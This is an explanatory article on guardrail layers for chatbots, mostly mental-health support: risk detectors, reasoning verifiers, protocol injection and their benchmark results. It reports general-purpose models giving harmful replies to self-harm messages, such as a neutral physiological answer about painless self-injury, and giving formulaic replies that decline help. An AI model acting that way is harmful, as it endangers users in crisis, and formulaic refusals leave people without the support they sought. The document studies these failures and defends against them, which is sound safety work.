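# Protocol-guided replies and reasoning-based verifiers as guardrails for any language model

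## What a protocol-guided guardrail is

A protocol-guided guardrail is a safety layer around a chatbot. The layer screens a conversation for signs of risk, has a language model reason about whether the risk is real, and then gives the chatbot written instructions for its reply. Some designs also check the finished reply and change it if it breaks a rule. Because the layer is separate from the chatbot's underlying model, developers can in principle keep it when they replace that model.

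The most direct evidence that such a layer improves replies comes from mental-health chatbots. These chatbots do harm if they fail to recognize that a user is suicidal, but if they answer every dark remark with a hotline number, people may become less willing to confide in them. Content moderation and business chatbots use many of the same components with different rules.

### The model and the layer around it

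A large language model produces text by continuing its prompt, the text it receives. In a chatbot, the prompt contains the conversation so far, usually preceded by a system prompt, which gives the developer's instructions for every conversation. The response model is the language model that writes the reply the user sees.

Some response models are proprietary. They run on their owner's servers, and other developers send them prompts and receive text over an API (application programming interface), with no access to the model's internals. Owners of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and retrain the models. A guardrail that needs only the input and output text can work with both kinds, and is in that sense model-agnostic. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues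 (2026) call their layer "portable", meaning that the response model can change, though the layer's own components may still depend on particular models.

### One message through the pipeline

Suppose a user tells a support chatbot about a failing marriage and then writes, "I want to end it." The sentence could refer to the marriage or to the user's life. *MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) gives the same sentence as an example of suicidal ideation, and "I'm drowning in work" as an example of harmless metaphor.

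The detector runs first and flags this message. It is a classifier small and fast enough to run on every user message. It processes each message together with the conversation before it and assigns a category such as safe, self-harm or harm to others. Developers tune it to miss as little as possible and accept the false alarms that result.

A flagged message goes to the verifier, a larger model that compares it with written criteria and considers whether the user means something present or planned, or something long past, and whether the phrase is a figure of speech. The detector is poor at weighing context this way, but running the verifier on every message would be slow and expensive. If the earlier conversation made it plain that the user meant the marriage, the verifier would dismiss the flag and the chatbot would carry on as before. Here the context leaves the meaning unclear. The policy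 that Areias and colleagues wrote for their verifier, the "pass-gate", calls for clarification in such cases before any decision to escalate.

In protocol injection, the layer adds instructions to the response model's prompt before any reply reaches the user. The instructions come from a protocol, a fixed written procedure that states what triggers a special response and what the reply must and must not contain. For this message, the instructions might be to acknowledge the user's distress, ask directly whether the user is thinking of suicide, and avoid assuming the answer. The response model then writes the reply with the whole conversation still in its prompt, so unlike stock text, the reply can ask the question in words that fit what the user has said about the marriage.

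A response model can still fail to follow the instructions in its prompt or add something dangerous, such as a medication dose, and only a check of the finished reply can catch this. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) built a layer that checks the reply and then keeps it, appends a line referring the user to professional help, or replaces it with a fallback message.

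This pipeline joins two published designs. The design by Areias and colleagues ends once the protocol has shaped the reply, and the one by Lyu and colleagues takes an existing reply as its input. The two can conflict because Lyu and colleagues make their layer fail-closed, meaning that it treats anything uncertain as unsafe. The reply must therefore name a crisis resource even when the crisis signal is uncertain. A gentle clarifying question with no hotline number would satisfy the first design but break the rules of the second. A developer who wants both stages has to write one protocol for them to share.

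### Counting right and wrong flags

Crises are rare even in therapy-like conversations, which makes a detector's performance easy to misjudge. Farinhas and colleagues had psychologists play patients in chats with a language model. Other psychologists labeled 1,134 of the resulting user messages and marked only 3.7% as risky, although a quarter of the conversations contained at least one risky message. The table below applies that rate to 1,000 messages, assuming a detector that is right about nine times in ten on both risky and safe messages.

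| | Detector flags it | Detector lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky message | 33 | 4 | 37 |
| Safe message | 96 | 867 | 963 |

Sensitivity is the share of risky messages the detector flags, here 33 of 37, or 89%. Specificity is the share of safe messages it does not flag, here 867 of 963, or 90%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here only 33 of 129, or 26%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, so a low value of either lowers it. It is calculated as 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity), which comes to 0.40.

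Precision depends heavily on how common risk is. On a public set of prompts, Areias and colleagues measured almost the same sensitivity and specificity (0.89 and 0.90) for their detector alone, and its precision was 0.91. Those figures imply that about half of the prompts were risky. In the stream of messages in the table, a detector of the same quality would raise three false alarms for every true one. A developer could not sensibly attach a crisis response to each of those flags, which is the main argument for putting a verifier behind the detector.

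### Training, standing instructions and filters

Developers have simpler ways to make a chatbot safer, and a wrapper has to justify itself against them.

Most safety work happens inside the model. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model during training for appropriate answers, so that it learns to respond safely. In a December 2025 post on protecting users' well-being, Anthropic reported that its newest Claude models responded appropriately to about 99% of single messages that carried clear risk of suicide or self-harm, and refused fewer than one in a thousand harmless requests. In longer conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios and Sonnet 4.5 in 78%, compared with 56% for the older Opus 4.1. A wrapper might prevent some of the remaining failures, but the improvement over Opus 4.1 shows how many one new generation of models can eliminate. A more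 certain advantage of the wrapper is control, because a clinic that uses a proprietary model through an API cannot retrain it but can still write its own protocol.

The system prompt is the simplest place to put safety instructions. Protocol injection is also a form of prompting, but it differs in timing. A system prompt carries the same guidance into every conversation, and the response model has to recognise when it applies while composing an answer. The wrapper makes that judgement separately and supplies the relevant instructions only after confirming the risk. Areias and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Reichenpfader and colleagues in which more than a third of replies were inappropriate even though system prompts encouraged suitable responses to suicide risk. This was mainly because the model took too little account of the conversation and underestimated how serious the situation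 was. The result supports assessing context separately, but it is weaker support for injection, since better instructions might also have helped.

A filter that only blocks can work with any response model, but it offers little in place of what it blocks. This matters more when someone discloses a wish to die than when someone asks for bomb-making instructions, where a refusal is an adequate answer. Some products avoid the problem by showing help beside the conversation without changing it. On Claude.ai, a classifier that detects signs of suicide or self-harm triggers a banner with helplines. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis et al., 2026) describes a similar arrangement in Ash, a chatbot built for mental-health support. An independent classifier triggers a banner without access to the conversational model's outputs, while that model handles risk in its own replies. A banner puts reliable contact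 details on the screen even when the reply is poor, but it doesn't improve the reply.

### How general-purpose chatbots handled a crisis

The case for doing more than this rests partly on *Between Help and Harm*, an evaluation by Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) in *JMIR Mental Health*. They pooled 239,606 user messages from 12 public datasets and drew a test set of 2,046. A language model, gpt-4o-mini, sorted these into six kinds of crisis or none. The six were thoughts of suicide, self-harm, acute anxiety, thoughts of violence, drug or alcohol problems including withdrawal, and risk-taking. The team dropped two messages on which the model's repeated labels did not agree. Some categories rest on very slight cues. In an earlier version of the study, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) list "I don't care what happens" as an example of risk-taking.

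Five models from 2024 and 2025 then answered each of the 2,044 remaining messages three times, for a total of 30,660 replies. An LLM judge, again gpt-4o-mini, scored every reply from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate) against criteria that psychologists, practitioners and people with lived experience of mental illness had written.

Average scores were high, between 4.55 and 4.94, and the share of replies with the lowest possible score ranged from 0.26% for gpt-5-nano to 2.79% for grok-4-fast. But 60% of the test messages involved no crisis, which makes the overall figures look better. On self-harm messages, 17.51% of grok-4-fast's replies (73 of 417) were harmful, compared with 4.80% of llama-4-scout's. Gpt-5-nano's rate never exceeded 1.2% in any category, so the rate of harmful replies depended heavily on the response model.

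The models did worst with indirect messages and requests for information. When asked whether a person could hurt themselves without feeling pain, gpt-4o-mini gave a neutral list of explanations, as if the question were about physiology. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues note that models gave such answers even though they could label the same inputs as signs of a crisis. If so, the models could recognise the risk but didn't use that ability when answering, which is the problem protocol injection is meant to fix.

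The other failure was the formulaic reply. GPT-4o-mini often told users in crisis that it was sorry but could not provide the help they needed, then suggested a professional. The judge typically gave such replies a 3. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* describes a study in which only 4% of chatbot replies to suicide-related queries contained evidence-based prevention content. A guardrail that produced more stock replies would reduce outright harm but would not fix this problem.

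The evaluation has limits. Each model received a single message with no system prompt or history, so the results describe bare models and not the products built on them. The judge's scores fell within one point of a human expert's 84% of the time, compared with 95% between two experts. The categories are also uncertain, because the four experts who labelled a validation sample agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They often split over whether a message showed an anxiety crisis or no crisis.

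Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that better system prompts could help immediately but would not be enough for nuanced cases, and that external modules beside or upstream of the model could add protection. They recommended this but did not test it. Lyu and colleagues present their rule-based layer as a response to that recommendation.

### Origins

The components of a protocol-guided guardrail existed before they were combined. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, October 2023) introduced an NVIDIA toolkit that sits between user and model as a proxy. Developers use it to write dialogue flows for the model to follow, to screen messages and replies, and to show default text when a message fails the screen. In the paper's test, gpt-3.5-turbo with both screens on blocked close to 99% of harmful requests and 2% of helpful ones, compared with 93% of harmful requests without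 the screens. Rebedea and colleagues still advised against relying on the toolkit alone for safety and wanted it to complement training. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, December 2023) introduced a Meta model that labels prompts and replies as safe or unsafe under a list of categories that developers can change. Older moderation tools enforced a fixed policy and did not distinguish the user's words from the chatbot's. Llama Guard's guidelines already covered some of what a good reply should contain. When a person expresses an intent to self-harm, any reply without links to health resources counts as inappropriate, however supportive it is. The model could detect a reply that lacked these links, but it could not write a better one.

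Much of the work that followed produced better detectors. For example, *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) presented IBM detectors designed for use with any language model. *EmoAgent* (2025) moved closer to steering, with a safeguard agent that monitors a user's emotional state and thinking and advises the chatbot on how to continue. In 2026, Areias and colleagues, who work mainly at the digital-health company Sword Health, combined a detector, a reasoning verifier and protocol-guided replies in one system, and had psychologists rate conversations with and without it.

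## Detecting risk in the conversation

Content filters usually sort messages by topic, but the topic of self-harm covers very different situations. One person mentions a suicide attempt ten years ago, another says that a week of deadlines is killing them, and a third plans to die tonight. A topic filter will flag the first and third, and perhaps the second. A therapist would continue the conversation as usual with the first two and respond differently only to the third. Farinhas and colleagues at Sword Health built their MindGuard detectors around this difference, using labels that record whether a message calls for a safety response, whatever its topic.

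### Choosing the categories

Clinical psychologists helped the team define three categories for user messages. Self-harm covers suicidal thoughts, stated or implied, as well as questions about methods and extreme hopelessness. Harm to others covers threats against identifiable people, violent thoughts with a target, and abuse or neglect of dependents. Everything else is classed as safe, including symptoms of depression, memories of trauma and figures of speech. However, a past suicide attempt belongs under self-harm if the user connects it to current suicidal thoughts.

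Self-harm and harm to others have separate categories because clinicians have different duties in each case. They assess a suicidal patient's risk and work out a safety plan with the patient. A credible threat to someone else, or a sign of abuse, can oblige them to protect the person at risk or report the matter. General-purpose filters tend to put all such threats under "violence", a category too broad for a guardrail to use in choosing a protocol. When a message shows both kinds of risk, MindGuard's label records only the more urgent one.

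Other teams include more kinds of risk. The six crisis types of Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues include acute anxiety and drug withdrawal, and *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) adds eating disorders and psychosis. MindGuard's scheme could classify a user who describes hearing voices but threatens nobody as safe. Its three categories are easier to label consistently and to match with protocols, but the guardrail can't respond to a danger that none of them covers.

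### Training on simulated therapy

MindGuard labels each user message as it arrives, using only the conversation up to that point. It does not label the chatbot's replies.

Training such a detector takes many examples of crises, which are rare in real conversations, so Farinhas and colleagues simulated them. With clinicians' advice, they wrote about 300 scenarios, each describing a patient's background, way of talking and how the risk changes during the conversation. In one, an isolated person who works from home talks about loneliness for five turns, then wonders whether anyone would notice if they disappeared, and in the eighth turn says that they want to die. In others, the risk recedes or stays ambiguous, and some are harmless throughout, such as one about a change of career. The language model GLM-4.6 played the patient, and a second model, trained for mental-health conversations, played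 the therapist without access to the scenario.

GLM-4.6 also served as the judge that labeled the results. It received all of a conversation's user messages at once, as a numbered list, and assigned a category to each. The team ran it five times and took the majority label. The judge could interpret an early remark in light of a later disclosure, which should make the labels more accurate, but some labels may rest on information the detector won't have at that point. For example, the judge might label the remark about disappearing as risky only because of what the patient says two turns later. A detector trained on such labels could learn to pick up early hints, but it could also learn to flag the same remark from people who never say anything worse.

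The process produced 5,812 user messages, of which 62.1% were labeled safe, 21.3% self-harm and 16.5% harm to others. Many of the safe messages were deliberately hard to classify, such as passing thoughts of death from someone with strong reasons to live. The team retrained two versions of Qwen3Guard-Gen, a general-purpose safety classifier, on these messages. The versions have 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, both small for language models.

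### Results on conversations with psychologists

The test set is the 1,134 messages that psychologists wrote while playing patients in 67 chats of about 25 minutes each. Only about 42 of the messages are risky. The three psychologists who labeled the messages all agreed on 94.4% of them, but agreement was easy because most messages were plainly safe. Krippendorff's alpha, which like Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.57.

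A detector of this kind gives each message a score, and the developer chooses the threshold at which a message is flagged. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on that threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen risky message scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The table also gives the false-positive rate, which is the share of safe messages that each detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 90% or 95% of the risky ones.

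| Detector | AUROC | False positives at 90% sensitivity | False positives at 95% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindGuard 8B | 0.982 | 3.1% | 5.4% |
| MindGuard 4B | 0.981 | 4.1% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.970 | 6.6% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 0.960 | 8.4% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B (strict setting) | 0.953 | 15.0% | 25.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 0.795 | 82.2% | 93.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.740 | 71.3% | 79.9% |

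The most telling comparison is with Qwen3Guard-Gen, the model the team started from. Retraining cut its false positive rate at 90% sensitivity from 15.0% to 3.1%, although part of that gain comes from switching to the categories the psychologists used for the test. Farinhas and colleagues report that MindGuard produces 2 to 26 times fewer false positives than general-purpose detectors. The 26 is for the 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard, which did very badly on this test. The larger MindGuard model produces roughly half as many false positives as Llama Guard 3 8B, the best of the rivals. The test set has only about 42 risky messages, so going from 90% to 95% sensitivity means catching two more, and the order of the top few detectors could easily change on another set of conversations.

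The team also tested whether detection changes what a chatbot does. They ran 145 scenarios five times each, with a language model playing patients who brought up a crisis partway through an ordinary therapy conversation. Whenever the detector flagged a message, the system instructed the chatbot to give a safety response. With GLM-4.6 as the chatbot and no detector, the conversation continued without a safety response in 25.1% of cases. MindGuard 4B reduced this to 7.6%, a cut of 70%, compared with 44% for the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model. Replies that engaged with the harmful content in a dangerous way fell from 13.7% to 3.3%. Two other chatbot models gave similar results.

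These figures don't measure false alarms, because every scenario contained a crisis. A detector that flagged every message would probably have scored best. GLM-4.6 both labeled MindGuard's training data and judged the outcomes, so any gaps in how it identifies crises would affect both the detector and the test.

### Setting the threshold

MindGuard's score is the probability that the model gives to the word "unsafe" when it writes its label. To choose a threshold, a developer runs the detector on conversations that clinicians have labeled, decides what share of the risky messages it must catch, and lowers the threshold until it does. A lower threshold also produces more false alarms. On the MindGuard test set, the larger model catches about 38 of the 42 risky messages at 90% sensitivity and raises about 34 false alarms. At 95%, it catches two more risky messages and raises about 25 more false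 alarms.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Call the cost of missing a risky message M and the cost of a false alarm F. If p is the probability that a message is risky, flagging it makes sense when the expected cost of a miss exceeds the expected cost of a false alarm:

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should flag every message with more than a 1% chance of being risky. Adding a verifier after the detector lowers this threshold further, because most false alarms then lead to an extra check instead of an unneeded crisis reply. The verifier can't catch the detector's misses, since it only receives flagged messages. The detector should therefore miss few risky messages, even if it flags too many safe ones. Areias and colleagues followed this logic in their own 4-billion-parameter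 detector, which they trained using the MindGuard approach with revised data and tuned for sensitivity.

The formula works only if the scores are true probabilities, and a detector's raw scores usually aren't. Nearly 38% of MindGuard's training messages were risky, about ten times the share in the test conversations, so its scores may well be too high for ordinary use. That is one reason to set the threshold from labeled conversations that resemble the chatbot's real ones instead of from theory. The false-positive rates in the table come from thresholds fitted to the test set. On new conversations, the same thresholds would give somewhat different rates of misses and false positives.

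Although it was tuned for sensitivity, the detector built by Areias and colleagues still missed about one risky message in nine on each of two public datasets. But both datasets consist of single messages, and the original detector, Sword Health's *MindGuard 4B*, performs worse on those and is not meant for conversations of only one or two turns, according to its model card. This leaves a gap at the start of a chat, when a user's first message may describe a crisis. A developer could cover this gap by running a second detector built for single messages.

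### Detectors for single messages and single replies

The filter that Nelson and colleagues developed at the health company Verily is a GPT-type language model with a detailed prompt. It receives one user message at a time, first classifies whether the message shows a crisis, and then identifies which types are present. *npj Digital Medicine* published the work in 2026, but the figures here are from the October 2025 preprint.

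The main test used 1,800 messages that language models wrote and two clinicians labeled, half of them crises. The filter caught 99.0% of the crisis messages and correctly passed 99.2% of the rest. OpenAI's general moderation model wrongly flagged only one harmless message but caught just 41.9% of the crises, partly because its categories do not cover all the crisis types in the test. The test was easy for a purpose-built filter. About 91% of the crisis messages stated the danger outright, and the harmless ones dealt with matters such as appointments, insurance and lab results, which are much easier to distinguish from a suicidal statement than a memory of being suicidal would be.

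Nelson and colleagues also tested the filter on 794 human-written messages from NVIDIA's Aegis dataset. It still caught 98.2% of the crises, but its false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 14.1%. They recommend using it to screen messages and having a person check the ones it flags, since even a good filter produces many false alarms when crises are rare.

A filter that reads one message at a time can miss risk that is only clear from earlier messages. In an example from Sword Health's model card, a user writes, "She pushes me, so I push her back." On its own, this could be about a quarrel between sisters. But the user had earlier described looking after a mother with dementia, and with that history MindGuard labels the message as harm to others. Earlier messages can also show that an alarming sentence refers to a film or to something long past.

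Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and the nonprofit ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) instead built a detector that checks only what the chatbot says. Mila (2026) announced it in July as an early version. It is meant to stop chatbots from encouraging young people to kill themselves or telling them how. The detector is a BERT model, a type of small language model that classifies text without writing any, and it can run on an ordinary computer processor. Developers can adjust how many misses and false alarms they will accept. According to ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail*, it reached an F1 score of 0.99 on 1,200 synthetic examples and a sensitivity of about 0.89 on a smaller set of indirect and coded cases written by people. The second figure is probably the better guide to real use, and ROOST acknowledges that the detector still needs work on real chatbot output.

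Since this detector has no access to the user's messages, it cannot recognize a user in crisis or a reply that is harmful only in context. "That sounds like the right decision" is a kind reply to someone leaving a bad job, but a terrible one to a suicidal user who has just said goodbye. A bland reply that ignores a suicidal message would also look harmless. However, the detector can catch a dangerous reply to a message that seemed safe, which MindGuard does not check for. It therefore complements a detector for user messages but can't replace one. Mila and ROOST plan later versions that cover user messages and longer conversations.

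MindGuard works within one conversation, so it would miss a decline that shows only across several weeks of chats. The team trained it only on English text, with at most 4,096 tokens (roughly 3,000 words) at a time. Even within a single conversation, a detector can be slow to detect danger that builds gradually. The one that Areias and colleagues used sometimes first flagged risk a turn or more after the psychologists had.

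### Testing for past and present risk

A good test of a detector needs cases in which the topic stays the same but the urgency changes. *CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025) provides such cases. Four mental-health professionals labeled posts from Reddit forums about suicide, abuse and mental health, 600 for testing and 420 for development. The labels cover seven types of crisis: active suicidal thoughts (with a method, intent or preparation), passive ones (a wish to be dead with no plan), self-harm, domestic violence, rape, sexual harassment and child abuse. The labelers also marked each crisis as ongoing or past. They labeled only the writer's own crises, so a post about a friend's injuries doesn't count, and they left the label off when the evidence was unclear.

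The models had trouble with some of the time labels. GPT-5 scored an F1 of 0.902 on ongoing self-harm but 0.700 on past self-harm, and smaller models showed the same drop. In one post, a writer with a long history of trouble with medication mentioned having once been afraid of harming themselves. Both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 labeled this as past self-harm, but the clinicians saw no crisis. GPT-5 did better on past rape than on ongoing rape, so past events are not always harder to label. Some of these labels also have few examples, and past self-harm has only 30 test posts.

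The best single model, Claude Sonnet 4, matched the clinicians' full set of labels on 82% of posts. The models' scores may be slightly too high because, after the first labeling, a psychologist reviewed 131 test posts on which the clinicians had disagreed with GPT and Claude, and could change the labels. Errors that the clinicians and the models shared would not have come up for review.

When Byun and colleagues trained open-weight models on about 4,000 further posts, overall accuracy rose, but two of the three models became worse at catching the rarer crises. A developer who picks a detector by its accuracy could therefore choose one that misses more of these crises. Google's proprietary Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no answer for 14 of the benchmark's 600 posts because its content filter blocked them. A guardrail that uses such a model as its first-stage detector has to treat a missing answer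 as a flag, or it will let through some of the most disturbing messages.

CRADLE Bench can't measure how well a detector follows a conversation, because each post is a single text whose writer usually explains the background. It also has no category for people who intend to hurt someone else. Areias and colleagues addressed both problems when they tested their full system. They had a language model turn the posts into patient profiles, some rewritten from the viewpoint of a person who intends violence. A simulated patient then revealed each story over many turns.

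## Checking flagged messages with a reasoning model

The detector that Areias and colleagues built flags one in ten harmless messages in the Aegis 2.0 prompts. That is too many false alarms to let every flag change the chatbot's reply. The pass-gate has to dismiss these false alarms without dismissing messages from people in danger.

### How the pass-gate decides

The pass-gate is GPT-5-chat, a general-purpose OpenAI model, with a prompt that contains a clinical escalation policy. AI researchers at Sword Health wrote the prompt with two clinical psychologists. The researchers used the same pass-gate whichever model wrote the chatbot's replies. Unlike the detector, they tuned the pass-gate for precision, so that a confirmed flag would usually be right.

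For each flagged message, the pass-gate checks the whole conversation for evidence of current or future danger. It confirms a self-harm flag if the user describes current or possible future self-harm. It confirms a flag for harm to others if the user's words suggest ongoing abuse, neglect, threats or hostile behavior.

The pass-gate typically dismisses flags on metaphor and exaggeration, academic or clinical discussion of violence and risky behavior, and questions about safety planning from someone who expresses no intent to do harm. It also dismisses flags on reflections about past events when nothing suggests a current risk. Someone who mentions an old suicide attempt may be telling their life story or explaining why tonight feels the same, and the pass-gate has to use the rest of the conversation to tell which.

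Some messages fit neither group. The policy lists hopeless remarks, figurative language and passive suicidal thoughts as cases that need clarification first. The protocol includes the same instruction, so the response model asks the user to clarify. But the self-harm protocol also lists passive suicidal thoughts as a trigger, so a user who hopes not to wake up tomorrow fits both the rule for asking and the rule for responding. This may make little practical difference, since the protocol reserves crisis lines for signs of imminent danger.

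### Results on single messages

Areias and colleagues tested the detector with and without the pass-gate on self-harm and safe messages from Aegis 2.0 and CRADLE Bench.

| | Detector alone | Detector and pass-gate |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0: sensitivity | 0.888 | 0.877 |
| Aegis 2.0: specificity | 0.900 | 0.984 |
| Aegis 2.0: precision | 0.907 | 0.982 |
| CRADLE Bench: sensitivity | 0.890 | 0.881 |
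| CRADLE Bench: specificity | 0.925 | 0.941 |
| CRADLE Bench: precision | 0.882 | 0.904 |

On Aegis, the pass-gate removed about 84% of the false alarms and about 1% of the correct flags. On CRADLE Bench, it also removed about 1% of the correct flags, but only about a fifth of the false alarms. The 95% confidence intervals for specificity on CRADLE Bench overlap heavily (0.879 to 0.957 without the pass-gate and 0.898 to 0.969 with it), so the true gain there may be close to zero.

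The difference probably comes from the safe messages. Even harmless posts from the Reddit forums behind CRADLE Bench can look very much like a crisis. Users of a support chatbot may write both kinds of message. The pass-gate was also given only single messages, without the earlier conversation it is meant to use.

### What the second stage gains when risk is rare

Both datasets contain a far higher proportion of risky messages than a chatbot would normally receive. The table applies the measured rates to a hypothetical chatbot that receives 10,000 messages, 100 of which are risky.

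| | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis rates, detector alone | 89 | 990 | 8% |
| Aegis rates, with pass-gate | 88 | 158 | 36% |
| CRADLE rates, detector alone | 89 | 743 | 11% |
| CRADLE rates, with pass-gate | 88 | 584 | 13% |

At the Aegis rates, the detector alone raises about 1,079 flags, and more than nine in ten are wrong. The pass-gate reduces the flags to about 246 but misses about one more case. Even then, nearly two out of three confirmed flags are false alarms. This estimate is rough because the confidence interval for specificity on Aegis with the pass-gate runs from 0.955 to 0.995, which would put the share of correct flags anywhere between 16% and 64%.

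The same calculation works for any level of risk if it is written in odds:

odds that a flag is right = odds that a message is risky × sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

In the illustration, the odds that a message is risky are 1 to 99. At the Aegis rates, the detector alone multiplies these odds by about 9, and the two stages together multiply them by about 55. The pass-gate therefore adds a factor of about 6, compared with only 1.3 at the CRADLE rates. If 3.7% of messages were risky, as in the MindGuard test conversations, about 68% of confirmed flags would be correct at the Aegis rates.

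At the Aegis rates, the pass-gate prevents about 750 false alarms for each additional risky message it lets through, so it is worth having unless a miss is more than about 750 times as bad as a false alarm. At the CRADLE rates, that threshold falls to about 175. The detector runs again on the user's next message, so it may catch a risk the pass-gate dismissed, but a person in crisis may not write again.

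### Verifiers that read any written policy

A clinic could change the pass-gate's rules by rewriting its prompt. Some developers have trained models specifically to apply whatever policy an operator supplies. OpenAI released two such models, called gpt-oss-safeguard, with open weights in October 2025. Each model reasons about how the policy applies to a piece of text before labelling it. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), prepared with ROOST, describes this as "bring-your-own-policy" moderation, in which the operator's own categories, definitions and thresholds guide the result. The same model could apply a clinic's rules on self-harm and a bank's rules on financial advice without retraining.

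The larger model has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion at a time, and according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* page, it fits on a single H100, a data-center graphics processor. The smaller model uses 3.6 billion of its 21 billion parameters at a time. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares both with the general gpt-oss models they are based on. In the hardest test, each model received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if the label was right under every policy. The last two columns give F1 scores on two public moderation datasets.

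| Model | All policies right | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

Training on policies clearly helped, since both models beat their general-purpose counterparts on every test. The measure is strict, which helps explain the scores below 50%. A model that judged each of ten policies correctly 93% of the time, with independent errors, would get all ten right only 48% of the time. The low scores are still a reason not to give a verifier a long list of policies at once when a detector could first narrow down which one is relevant. The two model sizes score almost the same here, but the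 smaller one did far worse on the MindGuard test set, so a developer can't assume that a good score on one policy carries over to another.

OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can still outperform a model that reasons from the policy, and that the reasoning takes a lot of time and computing power. The company uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide which content its internal Safety Reasoner should assess. The detector and the pass-gate divide the work in the same way.

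*GSPR* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how to train a verifier of this kind. Most guardrail models learn from one fixed list of risks, which stays in the prompt throughout training. Li and colleagues used 19 lists containing 167 policies, including human-resources rules from technology companies and rules for education. For each training example, they put only a sample of the relevant list in the prompt, always including the policy that the text violated, and sometimes added a category for other risks. Because the list keeps changing, the model can't memorize it and has to use the policies in the prompt.

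The team first trained the model on 1,383 examples of reasoning from Gemini-2.5-Flash, then used reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each example, a program scores them, and training favors the ones that score above the group's average. The score is:

R = R_format × (α₁ × R_safety + α₂ × R_category)

R_safety is 1 if the model correctly classifies the text as safe or unsafe, and R_category is 1 if it names the right policy. Both are otherwise 0. The weights α₁ and α₂ add up to 1. R_format is 0 for an answer in the wrong format, 0.5 for one that adds unnecessary text after the reasoning ends, and 1 for a well-formed one. A model that correctly flags a text as unsafe but names the wrong policy can therefore still earn part of the reward.

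Protocol-guided replies need the right risk category because it determines which protocol applies. Naming the category is also harder than spotting a risk. In Li and colleagues' tests on four datasets, GPT-5 judged safety correctly 84.8% of the time but chose the right category only 75.4% of the time. They report that GSPR names categories more than 45% more accurately than earlier guardrails trained with reinforcement learning. That comparison favors GSPR because the earlier model in their tests, RSafe, was designed only to separate safe from unsafe.

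### Whether reasoning improves the verdict

The results for the pass-gate do not show that reasoning caused the improvement. GPT-5-chat is a far more capable model than the small detector, so a yes or no from it without reasoning might have removed many of the same false alarms. Areias and colleagues did not test this, or compare the pass-gate with a stricter detector threshold.

*Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025) offers a cleaner comparison. The NVIDIA researchers trained different versions of one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the same set of labeled examples. One version gives the label directly, while another writes out its reasoning first, having been trained on explanations from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. A third reasons in a single sentence, and a fourth can work with or without reasoning. The table gives average F1 scores.

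| Version | Standard safety benchmarks | Custom policies |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without reasoning | 0.832 | 0.845 |
| Full reasoning | 0.841 | 0.878 |
| One sentence of reasoning | 0.841 | 0.854 |
| Trained on both, reasoning off | 0.847 | 0.855 |
| Trained on both, reasoning on | 0.846 | 0.868 |

On standard benchmarks, reasoning adds about one point, and a one-sentence explanation of about 15 tokens works as well as a full one of about 300. The version trained on both does slightly better still, even with reasoning switched off. Most of the small benefit therefore seems to come from training with explanations, so the verifier doesn't have to write one for every message.

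The results differ for custom policies, where reasoning helped on one of two benchmarks. It made almost no difference (0.876 against 0.871) on the benchmark with rules such as a ban on tax advice. On the other, CoSA, full reasoning raised the score from 0.818 to 0.882. CoSA's policies may contradict what the model learned in training, for example by allowing slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in legal work. A clinical protocol can conflict with ordinary moderation in a similar way, since it requires the verifier to let a user talk at length about a past suicide attempt. Reasoning is therefore more promising for the pass-gate than the standard benchmarks suggest, though Sreedhar and colleagues did not test clinical policies.

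Reasoning can also make a guardrail worse. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained the same Llama model on three datasets and tested each version on all three. With ordinary training, the versions that reasoned step by step scored lower than those that didn't in all nine combinations of training and test data. In one case, F1 fell from 81.3% to 52.6%. The researchers attribute this to ordinary training giving every word of the output equal weight. An answer may contain dozens of words of reasoning and a one-word verdict, so the model learns mainly to imitate the reasoning.

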